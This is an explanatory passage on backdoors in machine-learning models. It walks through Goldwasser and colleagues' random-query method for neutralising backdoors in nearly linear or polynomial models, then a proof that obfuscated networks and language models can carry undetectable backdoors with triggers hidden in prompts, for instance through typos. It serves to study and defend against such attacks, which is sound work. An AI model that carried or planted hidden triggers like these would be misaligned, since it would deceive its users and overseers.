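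One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts but makes random errors on 15% of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits, and the user wants 37 + 45. The user picks a random number, such as 61, and has the program calculate 37 + 61 = 98 and 45 − 61 = −16, which counts as 84. The program then adds 98 and 84 to get 182, which counts as 82. All three steps are correct in about 61% of attempts (0.85³). After many attempts with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly 82, even if the program always gets 37 + 45 wrong.

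The same idea works for a linear function. Suppose a model should calculate 2a + 3b + 1 from two features between 0 and 10, and the attacker has changed its answer for (4, 5) from 24 to 0. The user picks two random points on a straight line with (4, 5), such as (6, 6) and (8, 7), and the model returns 31 and 38. Since (6, 6) is halfway between the other two points, the answer for (4, 5) must be 2 × 31 − 38 = 24. If the model were also wrong at (6, 6) and returned 0, the result would be −38. The user therefore repeats the procedure with new points and takes the median, which is 24 for results of 24, 24, −38, 24 and 24.

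The user must choose the query points so that each one, considered alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the permitted range. Otherwise, an attacker could corrupt the places where the queries usually land. With ten features and inputs in a ball around the original point, only 0.1% (0.5¹⁰) of the volume lies within half the radius, so an attacker could corrupt that region without noticeably reducing accuracy. Picking points evenly along a line from the centre would land there half the time, compared with 0.1% of the time for Goldwasser and colleagues' sampling method.

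Small errors grow in the calculation. If the model returned 31.1 and 37.9, the result would be 24.3, so errors of 0.1 would become an error of 0.3. With n features, the proof for the basic method requires most of the model's answers to be 20n times more accurate than the final result needs to be, or 2,000 times for 100 features. But the user needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features. Training a new linear model would take more examples for every additional feature.

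The proofs cover three classes of function:

- **Linear functions**, as in the example. A second method reduces the growth of errors if the noise in the true answers is harmless, but it needs some labelled examples.
- **Polynomials of degree d.** The user queries d + 1 points on a line. Errors can grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ, which is about 150 million for a polynomial of degree two in the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture.
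- **Fourier-heavy functions of yes-or-no inputs**, which are sums of simple patterns that each have a substantial weight. They include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The method uses the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then estimates their weights from fresh labelled examples. The result is a new model, so this isn't an input filter.

The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the user can check with labelled examples. The other assumptions concern only the task. The true answers must be close to a function in one of these classes, and the inputs must be spread evenly over the permitted range. A deep network that performs a nearly linear task on such inputs qualifies, but one that classifies photographs may not. Images with evenly spread pixel values look like static rather than photographs. The points on a straight line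 between two photographs are blends of the two, and there is no reason to expect their labels to follow a simple polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether common real-world data have a structure that would work.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the true labels follow no pattern, a user can learn nothing about one input from the model's answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in that case, a defender who can only query the suspect model cannot remove a backdoor more efficiently than by training a new model. They note that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues obtained a similar result, under cryptographic assumptions, for a defender who can read the weights.

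### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A supplier can, in theory, hide a backdoor so well that no efficient algorithm can tell whether it is there, even with access to all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* proves this for suppliers who obfuscate their networks before release, rewriting them in an equivalent but unreadable form. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic tools exist, including a very strong kind of obfuscation. For language models, it also assumes a way to hide a message in an ordinary-looking prompt, for instance through the choice of typos.

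An efficient method that reliably recovered these triggers would also reveal which models have a backdoor, which contradicts the theorem. So if the assumptions hold, filters that rely on trigger inversion to find the trigger can't work against every backdoor. They may still work against backdoors planted by ordinary data poisoning.

The theorem concerns what a user can learn from the model, while a filter acts on the input, so it does not imply that the trigger survives a filter. In the image-style construction, the trigger consists of a secret key in the least significant digits of the input and a digital signature that depends on the remaining digits. If a filter replaces a 128-bit key with random bits, the chance of restoring the key is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Changing the remaining digits invalidates the signature. The trigger is therefore as fragile as the exact pixel pattern in ImpNet.

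The researchers suggest noise and typo correction as defences, but warn that modified attacks could get around them. They don't construct such an attack or prove that one exists for every useful filter. Redundancy could plausibly help a key survive some noise. In text, a good paraphrase should destroy a message hidden in typos, but it would have to preserve one hidden in the facts the text reports. A message hidden in the facts would be a semantic trigger.

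Goldwasser and colleagues' method doesn't require detecting the backdoor, so it can work against undetectable ones. If the task is nearly linear and the inputs are evenly spread, a user could neutralise even a cryptographically hidden backdoor by querying the model at random points.
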